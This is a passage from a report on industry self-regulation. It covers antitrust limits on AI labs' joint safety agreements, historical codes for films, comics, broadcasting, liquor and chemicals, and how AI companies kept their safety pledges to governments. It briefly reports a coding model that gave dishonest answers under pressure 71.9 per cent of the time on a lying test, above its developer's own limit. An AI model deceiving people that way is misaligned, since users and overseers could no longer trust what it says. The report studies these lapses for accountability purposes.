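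The shared standard remained in use after the alliance closed. A trade body for advertising technology, the IAB Tech Lab, had already built GARM's categories into the codes that websites and advertising systems use to describe content. Verification firms also kept growing. In 2024, the year GARM closed, DoubleVerify's revenue rose 15 per cent to about $657 million and Integral Ad Science's rose 12 per cent to about $530 million. X had offered both firms' measurements to its advertisers since 2023. A brand can buy these services without making any agreement with other brands, so the legal risk is much lower. But nobody now publishes the platforms' results side by side as GARM did, which makes it harder for outsiders to see whether a platform is getting worse.

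X's advertising revenue is a rough test of how much GARM mattered. The Next Web puts it at about $4.5 billion in 2022, $2.2 billion in 2023, $2.6 billion in 2024 and $2.9 billion in 2025. If GARM had been holding a boycott together, its closure should have brought most of the money back. But revenue in 2025 was still about a third below its 2022 level, which suggests that most of the missing advertisers had their own reasons for staying away. The partial recovery is hard to interpret because some brands may have returned out of fear. Techdirt cites reports that X threatened in its sales pitch to add companies to the lawsuit if they did not advertise.

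### What rival AI labs may agree on

AI labs face more legal risk than GARM's members did because they compete with one another, and courts are much harder on agreements among rivals than on cooperation among customers from different industries. No court has yet ruled on a safety agreement between AI labs, so the following table is a forecast based on older cases.

| Agreement between labs | Likely treatment in the US | Why |
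|---|---|---|
| Sharing jailbreaks, signs of attack and safety findings | Usually lawful | No lab gives up a way of competing, as long as prices, customers and release plans stay out of it |
| Writing common tests that each lab may use or ignore | Usually lawful if the process is open | Courts weigh the effects, and common tests help buyers compare |
| Certifying the labs that pass | Depends on who runs it | Rivals could use the certificate to shut others out |
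| Promising one another not to release a model until it passes | Risky | It limits what each lab may sell and when |
| Pausing training or releases together | Very risky | Courts usually condemn agreed cuts in output outright |
| Refusing together to supply an unsafe lab or its customers | Very risky | It resembles what the Fashion Originators' Guild did |

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings belongs in the first row. Labs that share signs of an attempt to copy their models face fairly little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to close an account. Agreeing to ban the same customer, particularly one building a competing model, would bring them much closer to a group boycott.

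Safety certificates have led to antitrust suits before. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a gas burner maker alleged that the American Gas Association had denied its product a seal of approval based on tests its competitors influenced, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed and compared it with the Guild's boycott. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), one of the cases Yun relies on, the Court held an engineering society liable after volunteers with ties to a manufacturer used its safety code to suggest that a competitor's boiler device was dangerous. The standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning would face the same risk. The risk would be lower if outsiders wrote and ran the tests, and if cloud providers and customers were each free to buy from a lab that had failed or never applied.

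A joint pause may be the agreement that matters most for safety, but it is the hardest to defend legally. Two labs that agreed to hold back their next models for six months would be restricting output, which courts treat much like fixing prices. The labs would argue that the models are dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A professional society of engineers had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings, and the Court held that a defence could not rest on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable. The labs could also say that the pause gave them time for tests that make a better product. That might persuade a court to weigh the pause's effects, but few company lawyers would want to rely on it.

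Each lab can lawfully pause alone, and several can do so at about the same time without an agreement. But public signals carry some legal risk too. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with inviting its only major rival to collude, because its chief executive had told investors on a call what price terms would lead the company to end a price war. A lab that announced "we will pause if these two competitors do" would at least have to consider that case. Asking the government for a mandatory pause would carry much less risk, since the Supreme Court has long held that companies may lobby together for a law even if it would restrict competition.

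The best-known boycott claim among AI companies so far is Musk's allegation that OpenAI pressed investors not to fund its rivals. In January 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement on the legal standards for judging such claims, without taking a position on the facts, according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*.

### Proposals for legal protection

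*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues that legal uncertainty alone may stop labs from cooperating, even where they would win in court. It surveys reforms that would give labs a safe harbour, meaning conditions under which they could cooperate without fear of being sued. An earlier article by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, *AI & Antitrust* (2021), examined fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI developers and suggested how to design them to conflict less with competition law.

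Existing law offers several models for limiting the antitrust risk of cooperation. The mildest lets companies describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, though a favourable answer does not bind private plaintiffs such as X. A US law on joint research goes further. Partners that notify the government of a venture face single instead of triple damages, and courts must weigh the venture's effects. Congress extended these protections to standards bodies in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them, so the law could cover an AI standards body and leave the labs exposed. Other laws exempt some cooperation from antitrust liability. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange signs of cyberattacks, although Congress set it to expire in September 2025 and then extended it for short periods. The Defense Production Act created a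 procedure for companies to make government-supervised agreements for national defence. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

Only something like that last procedure could cover a joint pause. It requires the attorney general to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose, and it keeps officials involved. Those requirements would partly answer the objection that rivals were setting their own rules, but the pause could then happen only if the government wanted it.

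The main argument against an exemption is that companies can hide collusion inside a safety agreement, as some have done. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers had held technical meetings on emissions for years, which regulators might welcome. But they had also agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, and so assured one another that none would clean better than the law required. An AI equivalent would be a common test that every member could already pass, which would look like a safety norm but mostly protect members from a rival that wanted to be safer.

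An agreement can also favour those who wrote it. A pause keeps the current leaders ahead, and a start-up may be unable to meet rules that suit a company with thousands of staff, which is the complaint behind Aidan Gomez's "cartel" charge against the large American labs. The Justice Department has used competition law against an industry's self-restraint before, as it did with the US broadcasters' code. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on environmental agreements are meant to address these dangers through several conditions. Any competitor may join, nobody has to, members may exceed the standard, and they exchange no more sensitive information than necessary. The agreement must also either avoid a significant rise in price or loss of quality, or cover no more than 20 per cent of the market. A safe harbour for AI could use most of these conditions. The leading labs together would probably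 exceed any 20 per cent limit, so they would have to show that the agreement did not make their products significantly more expensive or worse.

Competition may also raise a standard without any agreement. Dutch supermarkets and poultry producers jointly planned to stop selling the cheapest kind of chicken, to improve the birds' lives. The Dutch competition authority objected in 2015, having found that shoppers valued the improvement at 82 cents a kilo but would be charged an extra €1.46. The supermarkets each adopted their own welfare standard instead, and by 2020 the authority reported that their chickens lived better than the joint plan would have required. However, shoppers could read a welfare label on the packet, while few of an AI lab's customers can tell how long it tested a model.

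## Film, comics, liquor and chemicals: older codes whose outcome is known

X's dispute with its advertisers is still before an appeals court, and AI companies' safety norms are only a few years old. Several American industries adopted voluntary codes decades earlier, and most of those codes have since ended. The consequences for a firm that broke one usually depended on a gatekeeper, a business that does not make the product but decides whether it reaches customers.

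### Seals for films and comics

In 1930 the main Hollywood studios adopted the Production Code, which listed what films could not show or say. From 1934 they ran an office that reviewed scripts and finished films and gave a seal to the films that passed. The studios could enforce this because they owned most of the important cinemas. Harrison's Reports (1954), a trade paper for cinema owners, reported that a film without a seal had not been able to play in those cinemas. That changed after 1948, when the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in an antitrust case and they had to start selling their cinemas.

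In 1953 United Artists, which owned no cinemas, released the romantic comedy *The Moon Is Blue* without a Code seal. The Code office had objected to words such as "virgin" and "seduce" and, as scholars later learned from its files, to the film's whole moral tone. According to TCM's *The Moon Is Blue*, no major studio had defied the Code in this way before. Boston banned the film. But in a December advertisement in Motion Picture Daily (1953), United Artists said the film had played in more than 3,300 cinemas in the United States and Canada and taken over $8.5 million in 21 weeks. The advertisement may have exaggerated, but Harrison's Reports counted almost 3,500 cinemas in 1954.

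The other studios did not immediately give up the seal. Samuel Goldwyn, one of Hollywood's best-known producers, asked the industry's trade association to revise the Code, which led to a public row. *The Censorship Story* (Independent Exhibitors Film Bulletin, 1954) covered the dispute. The studios loosened the Code in 1956 and replaced it with age ratings in 1968. Studios could then release films for adults, and cinemas still enforced the system, but through the much narrower rule of turning children away from those films.

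Comic-book publishers also had a seal, but they did not own the wholesalers that enforced it. In October 1954, after Senate hearings on comics and juvenile delinquency, they formed a trade association and adopted a code of 41 provisions. The association's reviewers checked each comic before publication. According to the comics historian Amy Kiste Nyberg, wholesalers then handled only comics with the seal, except those from Dell and Classics Illustrated.

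William Gaines, whose EC Comics published horror and crime stories, at first refused to join the association. He joined because wholesalers would not take his comics, quarrelled with the code's administrator over a science-fiction story, and resigned in October 1955. He then closed his comics business and concentrated on *Mad*, which did not need the seal because it was a magazine. The association did not have to punish Gaines itself, and other publishers had little reason to follow him.

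Marvel did much better when it defied the comics code in 1971. Its editor, Stan Lee, wanted to publish a Spider-Man story about drug abuse, which he said a federal mental-health official had suggested. The association refused permission, but the request prompted it to review the code. The revised code, which took effect on 1 February, eased the rules on crime, horror and sex but still did not allow stories about drugs. That same day, the association held a special meeting to reprimand Marvel, whose representative promised that the company would resume using the seal after the Spider-Man issues. Marvel published the three issues without the seal, and the association then added a section to the code on how comics could depict drugs.

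The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's *Amazing Spider-Man Anti-Drug Story Hastened Demise of Comics Code* (2017) treats this episode as the start of the code's decline, but the code lasted another 40 years. Marvel had broken only one rule, had given notice, and had promised to return to the code. The association also probably had more to lose from a fight with Marvel than from Gaines's departure.

The code suffered more damage when specialist distributors began to supply comic shops directly, because these shops would sell comics without the seal. New publishers used this route for adult stories. Members of the association also set up separate imprints for the shops and did not submit them for review, so they followed the code only where a gatekeeper still required it. In the 1980s DC considered dropping the seal, and the association gave it a looser code in 1989.

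Marvel left the Comics Code in 2001 and introduced its own ratings. DC announced its departure in January 2011, and Archie, the last publisher using the seal, soon followed. According to The Beat's *Archie drops the code*, Archie had decided to leave a year earlier but disclosed this only when asked after DC's announcement. During that year, outsiders would have counted two committed publishers when there was at most one.

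### The broadcasters' code

Television stations also had a seal, but they reached viewers directly. From 1952 the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) published a Television Code with rules on programmes and advertising. Judge Harold Greene noted in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982) that more than 65 per cent of commercial stations subscribed in 1978, and that they accounted for about 85 per cent of viewing. The code limited network affiliates to nine and a half minutes of commercials in an hour of prime time. A station that broke the rules could lose the right to display the seal, which probably meant little to viewers.

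The government ended this code without any subscriber defecting. The Justice Department sued the NAB in June 1979 over its advertising rules. In March 1982 Greene ruled that one of them, a ban on advertising two products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds, was illegal because it made advertisers buy more airtime than they wanted. He left the limits on commercial minutes and interruptions for a trial, but the NAB settled in July. The settlement barred the NAB from setting any such limits for ten years, though each station could still set its own.

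Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, asked the court to keep the limits on advertising to children. Greene sympathised but replied that only Congress could exempt a worthwhile rule from antitrust law. Congress limited advertising in children's programmes in 1990.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) noted that the lawsuit did not challenge the rest of the Television Code, but the NAB gave up the whole code by early 1983. An antitrust case can therefore end more of a voluntary arrangement than a court has found unlawful, as also happened when GARM, the advertisers' alliance, closed.

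### Liquor advertisements and the networks

The NAB's codes told stations to refuse advertisements for hard liquor. American distillers had their own ban, which covered radio from 1936 and television from 1948. Neither ban was law. In 1961 an advertising agency placed a whisky campaign on small radio stations, and the NAB's code office reminded its members that they could not accept such advertisements, according to Broadcasting Telecasting (1961). The distillers' ban lasted another 35 years.

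Brewers and winemakers had never accepted a similar restriction, and by the 1990s liquor sales had been falling for years. In March 1996 the distiller Seagram advertised its Crown Royal whisky during a little-watched equestrian event on cable television. It ran the advertisement again in June on a local station in Corpus Christi, Texas, and argued that the ban penalised distillers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1996). More small stations followed. On 7 November the distillers' trade association dropped the ban, according to the Minnesota Daily.

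The ban probably ended so quickly because Seagram's rivals wanted much the same thing. They were losing sales to beer and wine rather than gaining them from Seagram, and the ban kept all of them from responding. Seagram had also broken the ban publicly, so none of them had to be the first to do it.

But the biggest television networks, ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox, and most of their affiliated stations still rejected liquor advertisements in April 1998, and Seagram had to use independent stations in smaller markets, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). No regulator had required them to reject the advertisements. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses stations, had called Seagram's advertisements a "troubling new development", but a proposed inquiry won only two of the three votes it needed, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FCC deadlocks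 on inquiry into liquor advertising on TV*.

NBC broke ranks in December 2001, during an advertising slump, by agreeing to run liquor advertisements after 9 p.m., provided that each distiller first ran at least four months of messages about responsible drinking. ABC, CBS and Fox said they had no plans to follow, according to CNN Money's *NBC to air liquor ads* (2001). Two NBC stations in Maine also refused. One station's manager told the Bangor Daily News that this might change "if other networks start accepting the ads", which is the kind of conditional commitment Bicchieri describes.

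Congressional committees put pressure on NBC, and on 20 March 2002 it abandoned its plan to carry liquor advertisements. It had run only messages about responsible drinking, not product advertisements, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *NBC halts liquor ad plan*. By then, more than five years after the distillers lifted their ban, no big network had carried a liquor product advertisement. Late-night network programmes began to accept them only in the early 2010s.

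The networks had several reasons to keep refusing liquor ads. They depended on the goodwill of Congress, and brewers, who already advertised with them, did not want competition from vodka. These reasons did not depend on the NAB's code, so the refusal lasted for decades after the code ended.

### Responsible Care and the missing sanctions

Chemical companies have no such gatekeeper, because few people choose a factory's products by how much the factory pollutes. Their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public tended to blame the whole industry for the failings of individual companies. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who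 has studied such codes, points out that trade associations tend to impose environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts.

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices. The rules required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so by the time King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme worked.

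King and Lenox tracked 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that US law requires factories to file. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, judging danger by the size of accidental spill that triggers an official emergency response. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what a plant of its size and line of business would normally emit that year.

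The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than those that didn't, and dirtier than similar non-members. Members then reduced their emissions, relative to their sectors, more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that controls for permanent differences between companies, this gap was no longer statistically significant. But that method estimates the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and most members did neither. The results are therefore no evidence that Responsible Care made its members cleaner, and only weak evidence that it made them worse.

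The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept to about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside attention to companies that had not joined. A dirty company could also use membership to look like a clean one, because outsiders could not easily tell them apart. More innocently, members may have reported their emissions more carefully from the start, or may already have made the cheapest improvements.

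By contrast, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. It twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that an industry code may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who can examine individual companies and have no stake in the result. They also noted that nuclear power had fewer companies and less competition, so sanctions were not the only difference.

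The chemical association later added outside checks. In 2002, replying to an article about the research, it said it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. This is a good argument for audits, but it comes from comparing programmes that also differ in other ways. A stronger test would compare the same companies' emissions before and after audits began.

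### What gatekeepers can do for AI companies

| Code | Possible gatekeeper | First major breach | How long the rule lasted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Cinemas | 1953, United Artists | 15 years, with revisions |
| Comics | Wholesalers | 1955, EC Comics | 55 years, with revisions |
| Liquor on television | Networks | 1996, Seagram | 8 months among distillers, over 5 more years at the networks |
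| Broadcasting | None | None that mattered | Ended by a lawsuit after 30 years |
| Chemicals | None | Hard for outsiders to see | Still running, with little effect on emissions in its first years |

Members of most voluntary groups dislike punishing one another, and gatekeepers solve this problem. GIFCT's board let X keep its seat for years without paying, but a comic-book wholesaler could refuse to deliver Gaines's comics. In the five-firm model, access to the wholesaler works like a member-only benefit that the group does not have to pay for.

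A gatekeeper can protect a practice even if it can't keep the group together. The networks could not stop the distillers from dropping their ban, but they greatly reduced what the distillers gained by doing so. Gatekeepers lose their influence when customers can get the product another way, as comic readers could once they had specialist shops. Gatekeepers were also often under pressure themselves, as when Congress held hearings on comics and pressed NBC over liquor. Campbell's *Self-Regulation and the Media* (1999) reviewed many such codes and concluded that self-regulation rarely achieves what its supporters claim, though it sometimes works as a supplement to government regulation.

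Cloud providers, app stores, large business customers and insurers could act as gatekeepers for AI companies. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a company that uses a model without an outside safety audit. Cloud providers are a more awkward choice because the three largest, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models, much as the old film studios owned cinemas. Refusing to serve a rival would be powerful, but the rival would have good reason to suspect a commercial motive, and courts might too.

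The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A wholesaler could see at a glance whether a comic had the seal, but an app store's staff can tell little more than a lab's customers can about how long the lab tested a model. An independent auditor's certificate might help, but only if the auditor could inspect the developer's work.

AI developers also depend less on middlemen. A lab can sell directly through its own website, and once it has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without going through a distributor. Developers of open models have a freedom that comic publishers gained only after specialist shops appeared. No American gatekeeper controls what Chinese labs release.

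The Production Code lasted another 15 years after *The Moon Is Blue*, and the studios used that time to negotiate a replacement. Frontier labs release new models every few months, so a gatekeeper that takes a year to react may be enforcing rules for models that hardly anyone still uses. NBC reversed itself in only about three months, before it had shown any vodka advertisements, but a company cannot recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

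The harms differ too. An offensive film upset the people who went to see it, and they could complain to the cinema. Many people whom a dangerous AI model might harm have no contact with the cloud provider or the app store. Chemical pollution is a closer parallel, since it also reaches people who are not customers. But King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. No public register records anything comparable for every AI developer, so a similar study of AI safety promises would be much harder.

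## Pledges to governments: how well AI companies have kept them

AI companies have made safety promises to governments as well as to one another. For the first few years, no law required them to report on how well they kept these promises, so researchers have had to judge them mostly by what they chose to publish.

### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first major set of promises at the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments. They would have people attack their models to look for weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also mark AI-generated pictures and sound, publish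 reports on what their models could do and how they had tested them, study harms to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promise to publish reports covered less than it seemed to. The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied its commitments about particular models only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that released the second-best model in the world did not have to publish a report on it. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither text set a deadline for publishing a report.

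The British and South Korean governments announced the second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of the White House signatories joined, along with xAI, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set the level at which the company considered risks intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The signatories also promised to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in assessing their models.

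Neither set of promises carries a penalty or assigns anyone to check compliance. The companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025 but left these commitments in place after the administration that had requested them was gone.

### Scoring the White House pledges

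*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two researchers separately answered them for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the pledges, which means a company accused of breaking one can often argue that it kept it.

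The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average for keeping their pledges. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest, with 13. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The researchers give the average score as 17 per cent in the abstract and 23 per cent in the results, a difference that comes from one company, Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the table. Companies have some reason to keep their security arrangements secret, but for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company gave a public answer, so the others could probably disclose more.

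Some scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated images and sound, but eight of them made no models that produce either. This added 13 percentage points to those eight companies' scores, because the topic made up 4 of the 30 questions. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

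The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 for the other companies. The first group of signatories also did better than the second, with 69 per cent against 45. These two comparisons largely overlap, because Inflection was the only company in the first group that was not in the Forum. It scored 37 per cent, much like the other non-members, so signing early does not seem to have mattered much in itself. The Forum's members are also some of the largest developers, with the staff to write reports and a lot to lose from bad publicity, so the gap doesn't show that membership made them keep their promises.

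Companies gave more flattering accounts of themselves. Eight had publicly discussed how they were meeting the pledges. Meta counted the documents it had released about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but didn't say whether they covered its AI systems. The researchers did praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each commitment alongside what the company has done about it. The page makes the company's claims easier to check.

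### Companies that disclosed less

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose, whether or not they promised to. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company out of 100 on subjects such as training data, risks and how people use its model. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral AI's from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

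Changes in method account for some of the fall. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rewrote the questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. All four finished in the bottom half. The 2024 average had also risen partly because companies disclosed new information in reports they wrote for the Index, and the 2025 average was close to the 2023 average of 37. Even so, the drops at Meta (29 points) and Mistral AI (37) stand out against 14 at OpenAI and between 2 and 6 at Amazon, Anthropic and Google.

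Mistral AI's fall is hard to interpret because it did not submit a report on itself in 2025, so the researchers had to look for the information themselves. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) also lists Anthropic among the companies that didn't submit a report, but Anthropic lost only 5 points. Meta did submit one, and its score still halved. It had released Llama 4, its flagship model that year, without a technical report. Meta is therefore the clearest case of a company that began to tell the public less.

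The five Forum members in the Index all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. IBM and the other two top scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than people using a free chatbot. If that explanation is right, the large labs are watching one another and each needs to disclose only about as much as its rivals, so all of them could disclose less without any one looking bad.

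### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported soon after the Paris deadline that most of the 16 signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of it. More frameworks appeared during the year, and by December 2025 twelve of what were then 20 signatories had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

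METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the rest. Inflection, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. IBM had the best transparency score but did not keep its promise, so a company's record on one kind of disclosure is a poor guide to its record on another. Most of the eight were some way behind the frontier, which makes the missing frameworks less worrying than their number suggests. But no government is known to have penalised any of them, including Mistral AI, which many European customers rely on.

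### Safety reports for new models

Labs usually keep the promise to report on their models by publishing a system card or model card, which describes how they tested a new model and what they found. In 2025 several labs published these cards late, with little detail, or not at all.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Weeks late |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
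| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Short, with little detail |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | None at release |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI) | August 2025 | Published, with a result beyond xAI's own limit |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | July 2026 | Reportedly none at release |

Google's lapse is the best documented. Google published no safety report when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use. It said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that such a model almost certainly fell under the White House pledge. Google told them on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". The next day its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to the campaign group PauseAI's *Google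 DeepMind's Broken Promises*. In the White House text, companies promised reports on "public releases", with no exception for experimental ones.

The six-page card that Google published on 16 April did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later Google added a reference to outside testers but did not name them. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the model's outside testers. Google had therefore given the kind of information that the Seoul pledge requires, but only five months after the release and after repeated requests from journalists, campaigners and politicians. The lawmakers also asked Google to treat a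 model as deployed once the public can use it, which would rule out the "experimental" defence.

OpenAI had a better excuse for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because its own o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The July 2023 pledge covers only models more powerful than the industry's best, and the Seoul pledge defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI probably did not break either. Nolan still listed GPT-4.1 among the signs that companies were pulling back. By then people expected reports on more models than the written pledges covered.

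xAI had not signed the White House pledge but had signed the one in Seoul. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues" of their own but said that they at least tested their models before release and wrote down the findings, and that xAI did not. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* also quotes Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who called it "false" to say that the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities.

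The following month xAI published a new safety policy and, according to Drew in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, broke it almost at once. The policy limited dishonest answers to 50 per cent on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, but Grok Code Fast 1 gave them 71.9 per cent of the time. The highly critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes xAI's defence from the model card, which was that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that xAI expected people to use it for coding, not as a general assistant. That may be a fair account of the risk, but xAI had set the limit before it had to defend a particular model.

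The largest labs commonly published model cards in 2026. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which presents the documents as trading cards for comparison, includes recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, published cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April, covers malicious use, loss of control, hacking, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026), Grok 4.5 came out in July without a card. This is weak evidence because the article appears to be machine-written, and a card may have followed the launch.

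Governments may have contributed as much as the norm to the labs' better record in 2026. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to follow their own safety policies. Federal officials also intervened before some releases. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess it, and that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models.

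### Whether one lapse led to the next

The order of events in early 2025 is consistent with each company's lapse encouraging the next. OpenAI published its system card for Deep Research late, Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Meta published a model card with little detail, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. Each company could have seen that the one before it had suffered nothing worse than bad press.

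Several facts count against a cascade. Llama 4 came out less than two weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Meta had presumably done most of the work on its card before Google's release. No company is known to have justified its lapse by pointing to a rival. The practice of publishing cards should also have kept declining in a cascade, but Google published its card after three weeks, and the large labs were still publishing cards a year later. xAI was not following Google either. The Index gave xAI 14 points for Grok 3, which came out a month before Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that the company disclosed nothing about the model's risks.

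The labs also had reasons to fall short of their pledges at the same time. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on companies to be first was stronger than it used to be. The new US administration wanted lighter regulation, and Vice President JD Vance argued at the Paris summit for prioritizing "pro-growth AI policies". These changes affected every American lab within the same few months. Shared pressure probably explains more of the lapses than imitation does, although the companies have not published how they made these decisions.

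Earlier lapses may have made later ones easier to get away with. Marks had to concede Google's and OpenAI's failures before criticising xAI, which weakened the complaint. But Google and OpenAI each argued that the rule did not cover the model in question, and neither argued that labs should stop publishing reports. *International Norm Disputes* found that norms between states usually survive this kind of objection, and the norm of publishing reports has survived so far.

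### Why quiet lapses go unpunished

Anyone can see on release day whether a model has a safety report. It takes an expert to notice that a report is thin, and outsiders often cannot tell that a lab skipped a test or ran it badly. Journalists were asking Google about its missing model card within about a week. Marks and Hendrycks disagreed about whether xAI had tested Grok 4, and the dispute could not be settled at the time because xAI had published nothing that would show who was right.

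Critics who want to punish a lapse therefore usually need evidence that the company itself holds, and companies that publish more supply more of it. Critics could accuse xAI of exceeding its limit on dishonesty only because its model card reported the figure. If critics punish only the failures that companies disclose, every company has a reason to disclose less.

The White House study avoids this problem by giving a company no credit for anything it keeps private, but a score of zero could therefore mean either secrecy or neglect. For some practices, such as testing, a lab could let an independent evaluator check the work in private and publish only the verdict. The Seoul text is a step in this direction. Under it, companies are meant to share with trusted bodies, including their home governments, what they cannot make public, but each company decides what to share.

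### Training on a model's written reasoning

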